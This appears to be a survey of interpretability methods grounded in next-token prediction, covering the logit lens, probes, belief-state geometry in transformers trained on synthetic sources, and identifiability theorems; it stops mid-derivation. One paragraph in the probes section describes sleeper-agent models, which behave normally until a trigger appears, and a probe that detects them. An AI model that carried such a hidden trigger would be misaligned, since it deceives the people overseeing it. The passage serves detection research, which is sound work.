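# Interpreting neural networks through the predictions they are trained to make

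## Next-token prediction and the case for reading a model through it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that people choose how a network learns but not what it learns. With a language model, though, researchers do know that training adjusted the numbers in the network to make it better at predicting the next piece of text. Several interpretability methods build on this fact. Some apply the model's own prediction step early, to its intermediate results. Others use the mathematics of prediction to derive what a good predictor would have to keep track of. Still others measure how the quality of the predictions responds to small changes.

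### What training rewards

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

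Training a model to predict the next token requires no separate labels, because the correct answer is already in the text. At each position, the training program computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The program averages the loss over many positions and slightly adjusts all the network's weights in the direction that lowers the average.

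Pretraining is only the first of three stages in Jurafsky and Martin's account. Developers then train the model on instructions paired with good responses, still with cross-entropy loss, and finally on people's preferences between responses, with reinforcement learning or a similar method. The argument for reading a model through its predictions rests mainly on pretraining.

### From a token to a probability

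Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. The vector starts out as an embedding, which is a learned list of numbers standing for the token at that position, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feedforward network (also called an MLP) transforms what is there. Neither part replaces the vector. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result back in, so that the state after the last layer is a plain sum:

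final state = embedding + everything the layers added

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that all the layers use and that does no processing of its own. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

Three steps turn the final state into a prediction. First, the model normalises the state one last time. *Transformers*, the next chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, describes a version that subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and offset. Next, the model multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the normalised state is that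 token's score, or logit. Finally, the softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1.

A tiny case shows all of this at once. Let the text be "Miles Davis plays the", a prompt from Northeastern's *Week 1*, a page of a university course on interpretability. Let the vocabulary have three tokens, and let the state have two entries, which after normalisation are (2, 1). (The example starts after normalisation for a reason: with only two unequal entries, the subtracting and dividing can give nothing but (1, −1) or (−1, 1).)

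| Token | Row of the unembedding matrix | Logit | *e* to the logit | Probability | Loss if this token comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trumpet | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.705 | 0.35 |
| horn | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.259 | 1.35 |
| thing | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.37 | 0.035 | 3.35 |

If the text continues with "trumpet", the loss is 0.35. A corpus contains many similar passages that end in different ways, so training does not simply push the model to be as sure as possible of "trumpet". Suppose "trumpet" and "horn" each follow half the time. The state (2, 1) then has an average loss of 0.85. The state (5, 5), which gives each word nearly half the probability and "thing" almost none, has an average loss of 0.70, and the lowest possible average is 0.69. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so training shapes the whole distribution and not just the top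 guess.

### Probes, and methods that borrow from the prediction task

The usual way to find out what a layer contains is to train a probe. A researcher picks a property, such as whether a review is positive or negative, collects labelled examples and runs them through the model. The researcher then fits a small classifier, usually linear, to predict the label from the layer's activations. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, note that probing is older than mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations and has since adopted probing.

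Probes can work very well. Barez and colleagues describe one for a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its prompt. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues fitted this probe on pairs of prompts as simple as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. Although none of these examples contained the trigger, the probe separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, where chance is 50%.

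But a researcher training a probe has to know beforehand which property to look for. A probe with enough freedom may also learn the property from the labels instead of finding it in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking for this by training the same probe on random labels and seeing how much worse it does.

A prediction-based method gets its readout, or its hypothesis, from the task the model was built for. In the toy example, the rows of the unembedding matrix give the direction for "trumpet" without any labelling by researchers. These methods can still require fitting, but they differ from probes in where their targets come from. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) separates the plain version, which applies the model's own output step unchanged, from versions that use a corpus to estimate how to transform a state before decoding it. Even in those versions, the target is the model's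 own behaviour. Similarly, a test for a geometry predicted by theory will often fit a linear map to the activations, as a probe does, but the theory supplies the target values.

A readout through the vocabulary produces results only as tokens, whereas a probe can test for any property that someone can label. *Sparse Readout Prism* gives the example "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", where the score for "bug" does not distinguish the software fault from the insect.

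There are three ways to read a model through its predictions. The first is to decode an intermediate state into scores over the vocabulary. Methods of this kind are called lenses. The second is to work out from the data source what an ideal predictor would have to represent, then check whether the model's activations have that structure. The third is to measure how the loss responds to changes. For example, *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) estimates how a component such as an attention head would respond if a given sequence of tokens became slightly more common in the training data.

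### Four claims

The case for these methods consists of four claims. A critic can accept some and reject others, and no single experiment tests all four.

**Predicting well requires summarizing whatever in the past is relevant to the future.** Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which embeds the current token and then unembeds it, so the best it can do is learn how often each token follows another. That is enough to predict "Obama" after "Barack", but not to continue "Miles Davis plays the", where the current token is "the" and the informative words come earlier. To reach a lower loss, a model must use those earlier words. Jurafsky and Martin list other sentences whose last word depends on more than the word before it. Predicting one requires knowing that roses and dahlias are flowers, and predicting another requires knowing who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. The model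 can discard any detail of the past that doesn't help predict what follows. In the theory of prediction, the ideal summary is a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden conditions that could be producing the text.

A counterexample to this claim would be a model that predicts as well as possible but has the same internal state for pasts with different futures. This cannot happen at the final layer when the pasts differ in their next-token probabilities, because identical final states give identical predictions. It could happen when the pasts differ only in their predictions for later tokens. A transformer can attend to earlier positions again when it reaches those tokens, so no single state has to summarize the whole past. Real models also fall short of the best possible loss, so they may use shortcuts that work on most text.

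**The predictions constrain how the model represents that summary.** In the toy example, the logarithm of the probability ratio between "trumpet" and "horn" is 1, and between "trumpet" and "thing" it is 3. Anyone who has the unembedding matrix can turn these into two equations and solve them for the state, (2, 1). Without the matrix, the probabilities don't determine the state, because rotating it ninety degrees to (−1, 2) and rotating the matrix's three rows the same way leaves every logit unchanged. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about the whole residual stream, which can be rotated along with all the matrices that interact with it without changing the model's behaviour. So predictions could at most fix how states are arranged relative to one another, not their individual coordinates. The claim that predictions constrain the representation is false if two models with the same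 predictions turn out to arrange their states in ways that no simple transformation can line up.

**The same output step can decode intermediate layers.** Suppose the toy state before the last layer is (0.5, 1.5), ignoring normalisation. The output step gives "horn" 0.51, "thing" 0.31 and "trumpet" 0.19. The last layer then adds (1.5, −0.5), and "trumpet" becomes the most likely word. Northeastern's course page shows a similar progression for this prompt, with the top word changing from "thing" to "jazz" to "horn" and finally to "trumpet". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this technique, the logit lens, as applying the final layer's transformation to earlier states, and warns that the result may be noisy in early layers.

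The middle of the network was not trained to be read this way, but reading it works partly because the final state is a sum of the layers' contributions. When the next token is "trumpet", the gradient pushes the final state (2, 1) in the direction (0.33, −0.29), towards "trumpet" and away from "horn". Every layer that contributed to the sum receives this same push, in addition to any gradient that reaches it through later layers. Training therefore somewhat encourages early layers to write in the output's coordinates, but does not force them to. According to *Transformers*, the stream represents the current token in the lowest layers and usually represents the next one only near the top.

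The third claim can fail in two ways. The obvious one is that the readout gives nonsense at a layer where other methods find plenty of information. The other is easier to miss, because the readout looks sensible but leaves out what matters. If the toy state had a third entry, and every row of the unembedding matrix had a zero in third place, that entry could take any value without changing a single probability, yet a later layer could still read it. Something like this seems to be common in practice. Elhage and colleagues found that in large models the unembedding mostly involves a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves most of them free for layers to pass information to each other. *PatchLens* (2026) concludes that information a model relies on may never show up as a top-ranked token.

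**The model uses what the method decodes.** This claim matters most for explaining behaviour, and the other three do not imply it. In the toy model, "horn" is the top prediction before the last layer. The decoded words are the same whether the last layer reads "horn" and narrows it down to a particular instrument, or ignores "horn", picks up "Miles Davis" from the earlier positions and adds (1.5, −0.5) regardless.

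To tell them apart, a researcher has to intervene by changing the state mid-run. Suppose the researcher subtracts 1 from the second entry before the last layer. If the last layer still adds (1.5, −0.5), it was not using that entry. The final probabilities will change anyway, because the stream carries the edit to the output, so a changed output alone does not show that any later computation used the word.

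An intervention with no effect is also hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues caution that a model may hold a second copy of the information, or reach the same answer by another path. The claim that later layers use a given word becomes untenable when repeated edits to that word and its spare copies fail to change what those layers do. There is already some evidence that the components where a behaviour shows up most clearly need not be the ones where intervening changes it most. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) found this in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, where they fitted lenses to the residual stream and to the attention and MLP parts of the layers.

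## Belief states, or what a good predictor must remember

To test whether a network summarizes the past in the way good prediction requires, a researcher must first know the right summary. Nobody knows it for ordinary text, so most work on the question uses artificial data. The researcher defines a process that generates tokens, calculates the ideal summary from that process, and then looks for that summary inside a network trained only on the tokens.

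### Hidden states and the update rule

The sources in these experiments are mostly hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is always in one of a set of states. At each step it emits a token and either moves to another state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. Hidden Markov models are very general, because for any distribution over token sequences there is one that produces it, though it may need infinitely many states.

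*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) began the current line of experiments on transformers. One of the simplest sources in this literature repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit. We can name each of its three states after what comes next.

| State | Emits | Moves to |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, always | One |
| One | 1, always | Random |
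| Random | 0 or 1, half the time each | Zero |

An observer who knows these rules but joins partway through doesn't know which state the source is in. The best the observer can do is assign each state a probability and revise these probabilities as tokens arrive. This set of probabilities is the belief state.

The revision follows Bayes' rule. Each token has a transition matrix, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a source in state *i* emits that token and moves to state *j*. The observer multiplies the current belief by the matrix for the token that arrived, then divides by the total so that the entries again sum to 1:

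new belief = (old belief × the token's matrix) ÷ (sum of the entries of that product)

The sum on the right is also the probability the observer assigned to the token before seeing it, so the same calculation gives the next-token prediction.

Suppose the observer starts with 1/3 on each state and sees a 1. Zero never emits a 1, so it contributes nothing. One always emits a 1, so its 1/3 moves to Random. Random emits a 1 half the time, so 1/6 moves to Zero. Dividing by the total of 1/2 leaves 1/3 on Zero, nothing on One and 2/3 on Random. If the next symbol is a 0, Zero's 1/3 moves to One and half of Random's 2/3 moves to Zero, so after "10" the observer is split evenly between Zero and One. If the sequence is "01" instead, the first 0 leaves 1/3 on Zero and 2/3 on One. The 1 then shows that the source was in One, so it must now be in Random.

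| Tokens so far | Belief in Zero, One, Random | Probability that 0 comes next | Probabilities of 00, 01, 10, 11 coming next |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0 |

All three beliefs give the same next-token prediction but different predictions for what comes after that. If another 0 arrives, the sequence "100" must continue with 1, and "010" must continue with 0.

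This is why training on the next token alone can reward a network for keeping more information than it needs to predict the next token. If a predictor merges "10" with "01" and the next token is 0, it can't tell whether it has seen "100" or "010". The two are equally common, so it can do no better than assign a probability of 1/2 to the token that follows, for a loss of 0.69. A predictor that kept them apart would have a loss of 0. The training data includes this later step, so training penalizes the merger even though it doesn't affect the prediction made immediately after "10" or "01".

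For a recurrent network, which carries a single state forward from token to token, this argument is a theorem. To predict each next token as well as possible, the state has to hold everything in the past that bears on the entire future. Shai and colleagues admit that the case is much less obvious for a transformer, which can go back to the earlier positions. They suggest a weaker condition, that the information must be somewhere across the layers at each position, and offer their experiments as support for it. (Some newer training objectives aim to force a compact summary instead of hoping for one.)

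Predicting a source's output can be more complex than generating it. The 0-1-random source has three states, but an observer can hold seven different beliefs about which state it is in: one uniform, three partly resolved and three certain. Simplex (2025), the research group behind most of this work, stresses in a progress report that its predictions concern the structure of belief updating, which is generally much more complicated than the generator.

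### A fractal in the residual stream

A belief over three states is a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre stands for complete ignorance. For the 0-1-random source, only seven of these points are reachable. Shai and colleagues wanted a harder target, so they chose a source called Mess3.

Mess3 has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the source stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that goes with its new state with probability 0.85, and each of the other two with probability 0.075. An observer who starts out considering all three states equally likely and then sees A assigns probability 0.85 to A's state and 0.075 to each of the others. If B comes next, the probabilities for the states of A, B and C become roughly 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. The observer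 never reaches certainty, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs.

The belief states form a fractal because of the update rule. Seeing an A moves every point of the triangle into a smaller region near A's corner, and seeing a B or C does the same near its own corner. The full set of belief states therefore consists of three smaller, slightly distorted copies of itself, each of which contains three smaller copies, and so on.

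The transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on Mess3 was tiny, with four layers, one attention head per layer, and a residual stream of 64 numbers. They trained it on sequences of ten tokens, without any information about states. They then ran sequences through it and recorded the last layer's residual stream, *a*, at each position. They also calculated the correct belief *b* for each sequence of tokens, and used linear regression to find the matrix *W* and offset *c* that made *Wa* + *c* as close as possible to *b* on average. This mapped the 64 numbers to three, which formed the fractal when plotted in the triangle.

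A regression can find patterns that aren't there, so the researchers ran several controls. They fitted the map on some of the sequences and tested it on the rest. They also shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, which makes the regression put every activation near the centre of the triangle. They repeated each control 1,000 times with different random splits and shuffles. When they ran the regression at earlier points in training, they found that the structure sharpened gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

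### What the fractal can establish

The picture attracted a lot of attention, partly because a fractal is strange to find in a neural network. The fractal comes from the source and Bayes' rule, so any system that computes the right state probabilities and stores them linearly would produce it. The regression is evidence that the network does this, and the shape adds to that evidence only by making an accidental match very unlikely.

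Another weakness of Mess3 as a test is that it can't distinguish a model that tracks the whole future from one that looks only one token ahead. Under its transition matrices, the probability of A coming next is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in A's state, and the same goes for B and C. The next-token probabilities therefore determine the belief, and vice versa, so a network that kept only those probabilities, in a suitable form, would produce the same fractal.

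The other source in the 2024 paper, RRXOR, does separate them. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 0 if the first two were equal and 1 if they differed. In three of its five states, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1: before the first bit, after a first bit of 0, and after a first bit of 1. An observer who joins partway through can have any of 36 different beliefs about the current state, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next bit.

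For RRXOR, Shai and colleagues could recover the belief geometry only by concatenating the residual-stream vectors from all the layers, not from the last layer alone. Distances between beliefs in the recovered geometry were only weakly related to differences in next-token predictions, with an R² of 0.31 (R² is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for). The network had kept distinctions that don't matter for predicting the next bit.

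The poor readout at the last layer makes sense, since the network only has to produce the next-token prediction there. Someone who looked only at that layer would have missed part of the belief. But a longer vector gives the regression more numbers to work with, so the RRXOR result depends more on the fitting than the Mess3 result does.

The RRXOR result therefore resolves the worry about next-token predictions, but not the more general objection. That objection is correct about what these regressions show, which is that the information is present in linear form and the geometry follows from that. The regressions don't show whether later layers use the information, and the 2024 experiments did not include interventions to test this. Shai and colleagues also said they did not know whether the network had a circuit for Bayesian updating.

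A transformer can't simply follow the update rule, because the rule needs the previous belief to compute the next one, and a transformer layer handles all positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that in simple settings transformers form intermediate fractals that resemble the ideal one but differ from it. A fuller version of the work, *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, explains the difference. The first attention layer carries out a restricted form of belief updating that attention can do in parallel, and later layers refine the result. The theory predicts the attention pattern as well as the geometry, which is stronger evidence than a regression alone because it ties the geometry to a particular calculation in the network.

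### Sources made of parts

Text depends on many things at once, such as the topic, the grammar of the current sentence and the writer's mood. Tracking them jointly would soon become impossible, because the number of combinations multiplies with each one added. For example, two parts with three states each have nine combinations, so a belief over them takes eight numbers (the ninth follows because they sum to 1). But if the parts are independent and stay independent given the tokens, the probability of each combination is the product of its parts' probabilities. The observer can then keep two numbers for each part, four in all, without losing any information.

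Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which of these a transformer learns. They ran three Mess3 sources and two Bloch Walks side by side. (A Bloch Walk has no finite list of hidden states, but its ideal summary is a vector of three numbers.) They gave each combination of the five outputs its own token, 432 in total, so the five separate outputs were not visible in the tokens. A joint belief would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and a factored one in 5 × 2 = 10. Accounting for 95% of the variation in the activations took about 100 dimensions at the start of training and 11 by the end. For the joint geometry, it would have taken 135.

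The main model's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few to hold the full joint belief. Models with 480 dimensions provide stronger evidence, because they had room for the joint belief but did not use it, and behaved much like the main model. The five parts also ended up in nearly separate directions. Varying one part at a time gave subspaces whose dimensions added up to 14, and together these subspaces spanned 12 dimensions, so they overlapped only slightly.

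The researchers then made factoring lossy by replacing some tokens with random ones before feeding them to the model. An observer who can't tell whether a token is genuine has to doubt its evidence about all five parts at once, so the beliefs about them become correlated and separate summaries lose information. The models still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, whatever the level of noise. Those trained with light noise stayed in this factored form, while those trained with heavier noise later expanded to more dimensions, which improved their predictions.

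This suggests that a large model's state might divide into small parts that researchers could study separately. But the sources in this experiment have the same weakness as Mess3. As Shai and colleagues note, the belief about each part corresponds one to one with the prediction for that part's next output. The experiment therefore tests how the network arranges predictive information, but not whether that information extends beyond the next token.

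### Mixtures of sources

A training corpus is also a mixture. Each document comes from one kind of source, such as a forum post or an instruction manual, and a predictor has to work out which. *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (Ray, Riechers and Shai, 2026) begins with two biased coins. One lands heads 80% of the time and the other 40%. Someone secretly picks one at random and starts flipping it. The first head raises the probability that it is the 80% coin from 1/2 to 2/3, and a second head raises it to 0.8.

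They then replaced the coins with two versions of Mess3 that used the same three tokens. Each training sequence came from only one version. An observer now has to track which version is active and what state it is in. The belief covers six states and so has five dimensions. It contains a fractal for each version, scaled by the probability that the version is active. As evidence for one version accumulates, its fractal grows and the other shrinks towards zero. Plotting all the possible beliefs gives two cones.

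A linear map from the third of the transformer's four layers recovered these beliefs on new sequences with an R² of about 0.985. The same procedure on an untrained network gave about 0.45, because an untrained network still passes on information about recent tokens, and recent tokens alone largely determine the belief. A moderate R² is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything.

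This experiment also addresses the worry about next-token predictions more cleanly than RRXOR does. With three tokens, the next-token probabilities vary in only two dimensions, but the network represented all five dimensions at a single layer. Two contexts with nearly the same next-token prediction could have activations that were far apart when their longer-run futures differed.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge how much of the geometry depends on assumptions. A network could hold the same information in the same number of dimensions by keeping two full-size fractals and storing the probabilities of the sources elsewhere. The cones follow only if the network updates its representation linearly, apart from rescaling, and reads probabilities from it linearly. The shapes are also clearest when training starts from small weights.

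### When no finite set of hidden states will do

Some sources, like the Bloch Walk, have no finite list of hidden states, but a short vector is enough to predict them. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) keeps the update rule from above but does not require the vector to be a list of probabilities. The entries of the vector and the matrices may be negative, as long as every token sequence still gets a valid probability.

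The tokens of the Bloch Walk are the outcomes of repeated measurements of a single quantum bit. An ordinary hidden Markov model would need infinitely many states to generate them. Another source, the Moon process, can't be generated by any finite hidden Markov model or finite quantum system. The networks themselves are classical, and their activations are vectors of real numbers that don't have to behave like probabilities of distinct states.

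For both sources, a linear map with an offset took the activations of trained networks to the short vectors the theory predicts. The fit was much better than for randomly initialised networks, and better than for a classical approximation that remembers only the last three tokens. *What Arranges Features in Activation Space* (2026) reports the same pattern in transformers and three kinds of recurrent network.

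These results change what "belief state" should mean. A network trained on the Bloch Walk stores a compact vector from which the probability of any future sequence follows. It can't be storing a probability for each hidden state if the process has no finite set of them. Even for an ordinary source, many different hidden Markov models can produce the same tokens, so researchers should be wary of assuming that a network has found the particular states they wrote down.

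### From synthetic tokens to text

Each network described so far was trained on a single toy language. In a talk, *The shape of beliefs and abstraction in neural networks*, Riechers (2026) said that the group has used these ideas to find and steer beliefs in large language models. Other researchers have tried to extend the work to models trained on text, with much less tidy results.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents without knowing what the corners might represent. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many directions with only a few active at once, and grouped the directions that seemed to belong together. The activity of 13 groups roughly filled such a shape.

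However, a group of features can fill a triangle by accident, so Levinson tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed in at least one of two tests, and none of three random groupings did. Only one of the five also stood out when Levinson pushed activations towards a corner and checked the resulting text. Its corners seemed to correspond to third, first and second person, though the second-person corner was hard to recognise in the text. Its predictive advantage also appeared only near the corners, and not inside the triangle, where a real mixture of possibilities should show up. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

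*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) took the opposite approach and put a known hidden variable into the text. Jerpelea generated 400,000 short documents with a small Gemma model, nudging its activations at every token along one of eight unrelated directions. A hidden Markov chain on a ring chose the direction, keeping the current one with probability 0.95 and otherwise moving to one of its two neighbours. The text still looked like ordinary, if slightly odd, prose. Because Jerpelea knew the chain and could compute Gemma's token probabilities under each direction, he or she could calculate the ideal belief at every token.

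A new 110-million-parameter transformer then learned from the documents alone. A linear map from its best layer predicted the ideal belief with an R² of 0.49. The map's top-ranked direction was the active one 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for the ideal observer.

This looks like belief tracking in something close to natural text, though one control shows that most of the score comes from recognising which direction has been active in the recent text. Jerpelea trained another model on text with the same eight directions, where the active one could jump to any of the other seven. This model wasn't trained on the ring, yet it reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52% on the ring documents. Only the remaining 0.08 or so of R² can come from predicting where the variable will go next.

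An R² of 0.49 therefore can't show by itself that a network has learned the transition rules. The control model may still have had beliefs, because its own source also had a hidden state worth tracking. Jerpelea's better evidence is that the two models performed the same before the first switch in each document. The advantage should disappear there because knowledge of the ring is useless until a switch occurs.

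Jerpelea also asked whether the eight states themselves, as distinct from the beliefs, lay in a ring. At first, the average activations for the states formed a ring in the right order. But just after a switch, the activations may still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and this alone would arrange the averages in a ring. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first switch, the ring was no longer visible in the two main directions of variation.

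A targeted search for a circular pattern still found one that explained 38% of the variation between the states, only moderately more than the 29% expected on average from an arbitrary ordering of eight points (two dimensions out of seven). But the true order did better than all 2,519 alternatives, and it did not stand out in the control models, so the ring seems real but faint. Jerpelea did not test whether the model uses it.

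*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on long lists of integers drawn from a normal distribution, for instance with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely followed that distribution. As the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700, the model's activations moved along a smooth curve.

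Linear classifiers could separate the means at every layer, with 87% to 99% accuracy. But a classifier trained to separate 300 from 350 worked only for nearby values, as one would expect on a curve. In the steering experiments, moving activations in a straight line from the 300 cluster towards the 700 cluster brought the predicted mean to 500 but made the predictions far too spread out, while following the curve kept the spread close to 100. These edits changed last-layer activations, so they show how the output depends on the geometry but not whether any later layer uses it.

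The curve can be consistent with the straight-line maps of the toy experiments, because normal distributions with different means already form a curve in the space of all distributions. The point halfway between one centred on 300 and one centred on 700 is an even mixture of the two, with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 224. A network that stored probabilities linearly would therefore show a curve as the mean changed.

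The results were harder to interpret when Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. An ideal observer who assumed a single unchanging normal distribution would average all the numbers so far, and 100 numbers after the switch would still expect a mean of about 336. Llama's predicted mean moved to 700 much faster, though its predicted spread took about 300 tokens to settle. By that standard, Llama is not an ideal Bayesian observer. But an observer who allowed for sudden changes, which are common in text, would also adjust quickly. Whether Llama counts as ideal therefore depends on which source the researcher assumes the model is predicting, and nobody can specify that source for a model trained on ordinary text.

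## How much a model's predictions determine about its inside

Two questions determine what researchers can conclude about the inside of a language model from its predictions. One is whether two models that make the same predictions must have the same representations. The other is whether a model that predicts accurately has captured the process that generated its data. The answers can differ, because two models could share a representation that misses that process.

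### What equal predictions fix

Identifiability is the extent to which a model's output distribution determines its internal representations. The theorems about it start from the output step in the toy example. Let *f*(*x*) be the final, normalised state for a context *x*, and let *g*(*y*) be the row of the unembedding matrix for a token *y*. Then

*p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*))

where ∝ means that the softmax still has to divide by the total over the vocabulary.

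Rotating the toy state and the matrix's rows together left every prediction unchanged. Many other transformations do the same. Take any invertible matrix *A*, multiply every state by it, and multiply every row by its inverse transpose, *A*⁻ᵀ. The two cancel in the dot product:

(*A f*) · (*A*⁻ᵀ *g*) = *f*ᵀ *A*ᵀ *A*⁻ᵀ *g* = *f* · *g*

For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Its inverse transpose has the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1).

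| Vector | Original | Transformed | Logit in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| State for "Miles Davis plays the" | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | |
| Row for "trumpet" | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 2 |
| Row for "horn" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Row for "thing" | (−1, 1) | (−1, 2) | −1 |

Unlike a rotation, this transformation changes distances. The states (2, 1) and (5, 5) are 5 apart before it and about 8.1 apart after it. So the predictions can't determine how far apart two contexts are inside a model. But *A* keeps straight lines straight, and if a flat boundary separated two groups of states before, a flat boundary still separates them afterwards.

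Under one condition, linear transformations like this are the only ones that leave the predictions alone. To see why, choose a reference token *y*₀ and subtract its row from all the others, so that *g*₀(*y*) = *g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀). The log odds between any token and the reference token are then a plain dot product:

log(*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*y*₀ | *x*)) = *f*(*x*) · *g*₀(*y*)

Suppose a second model, with states *f*′ and rows *g*′, makes the same predictions. Then *f*(*x*) · *g*₀(*y*) = *f*′(*x*) · *g*′₀(*y*) for every context and token. If the states have *d* entries, then *d* tokens whose *g*₀ vectors are linearly independent give *d* equations, and solving them gives

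*f*(*x*) = *T f*′(*x*) and *g*₀(*y*) = *T*⁻ᵀ *g*′₀(*y*)

The matrix *T* depends only on the token rows, so the same one works for every context.

The condition is known as diversity, and *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) writes it as span(*f*) = span(*g*₀) = ℝᵈ. This means the states must point in enough different directions to fill all *d* dimensions, and so must the differences between token rows. Language models usually have far more tokens than dimensions (GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and around a thousand dimensions), so there are plenty of rows to fill the space.

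### Parts of the state that no token direction reads

If the rows don't span the space, part of the state has no effect on any logit, as with the third entry added to the toy state earlier. One model could store the length of the text there and another the square of the length, and their predictions would be identical. Only the output step uses the final state, so the prediction loss doesn't depend on that entry.

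Marconato and colleagues proved a more general theorem that allows for this. Let *M* be the part of the state space that contributes to the dot products, *N* the corresponding part for the token rows, and *P* a projection onto one of these parts. Two models make the same predictions if and only if linear maps connect the parts that matter. For the states, this means

*P*_M *f*(*x*) = *T P*_M′ *f*′(*x*)

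with a matching equation for the rows. The two models must share a vocabulary but can have different numbers of dimensions.

The "all or none" theorem applies this to questions that someone might add to a text. Let *s* be a text and *q* a question such as "Is the text written in English?". A model represents *q* linearly if its state after the question is a linear function of its state before the question, plus an offset, at least in a set of directions Γ that decide the answer:

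*P*_Γ *f*(*s* followed by *q*) = *P*_Γ (*A*_q *f*(*s*) + *a*_q)

When this holds, a linear probe on *f*(*s*) can recover the model's odds of "yes" against "no" before the question arrives. The theorem also requires that Γ lie within *N* and that the directions of *f*(*s*) the equation uses lie within *M*. Then either every model with the same predictions represents *q* linearly or none does, because the other model's relevant states are a linear transformation of the first model's, and composing linear maps gives another linear map.

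This explains why a linear property found in one model should turn up in others, but not why any model has it, since the theorem equally allows that none do. The theorem also doesn't cover everything that researchers see in practice. The difference between the rows for "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference between the rows for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within *N*, being parallel is a property of the predictions: the log odds of one pair are a fixed multiple of the log odds of the other in every context. Outside *N*, the vectors could point in any direction. Yet the parallels show up in plots of the directions with the most variation, where large distortions outside *N* would hide them. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the architecture or the training algorithm may favour some of the equivalent models over others.

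### A derivation of concept directions

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to explain where the linearity comes from. Their argument needs several premises:

1. Discrete hidden concepts *c*, such as topic and tense, produce both the context and the next token. Once the concepts are fixed, the context has no further influence on the next token, so *p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *c*) *p*(*c* | *x*).
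2. The model's predictions equal the true probabilities.
3. The token rows satisfy the diversity condition.
4. The context and the next token together almost determine the concepts. The best guess at *c* has probability 1 − ε, with ε close to zero.
5. Among the tokens that serve to solve for the state, swapping one for another barely changes the probabilities of the concepts. This must hold when the token is the only evidence, and also when the context is known. In the second case, log *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*ᵢ) and log *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*₀) may differ by at most a small δ for every *c*.

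The conclusion is that the state is approximately a linear function of the log probabilities of the concepts:

*f*(*x*) ≈ *B* log *p*(*c* | *x*) + *b*

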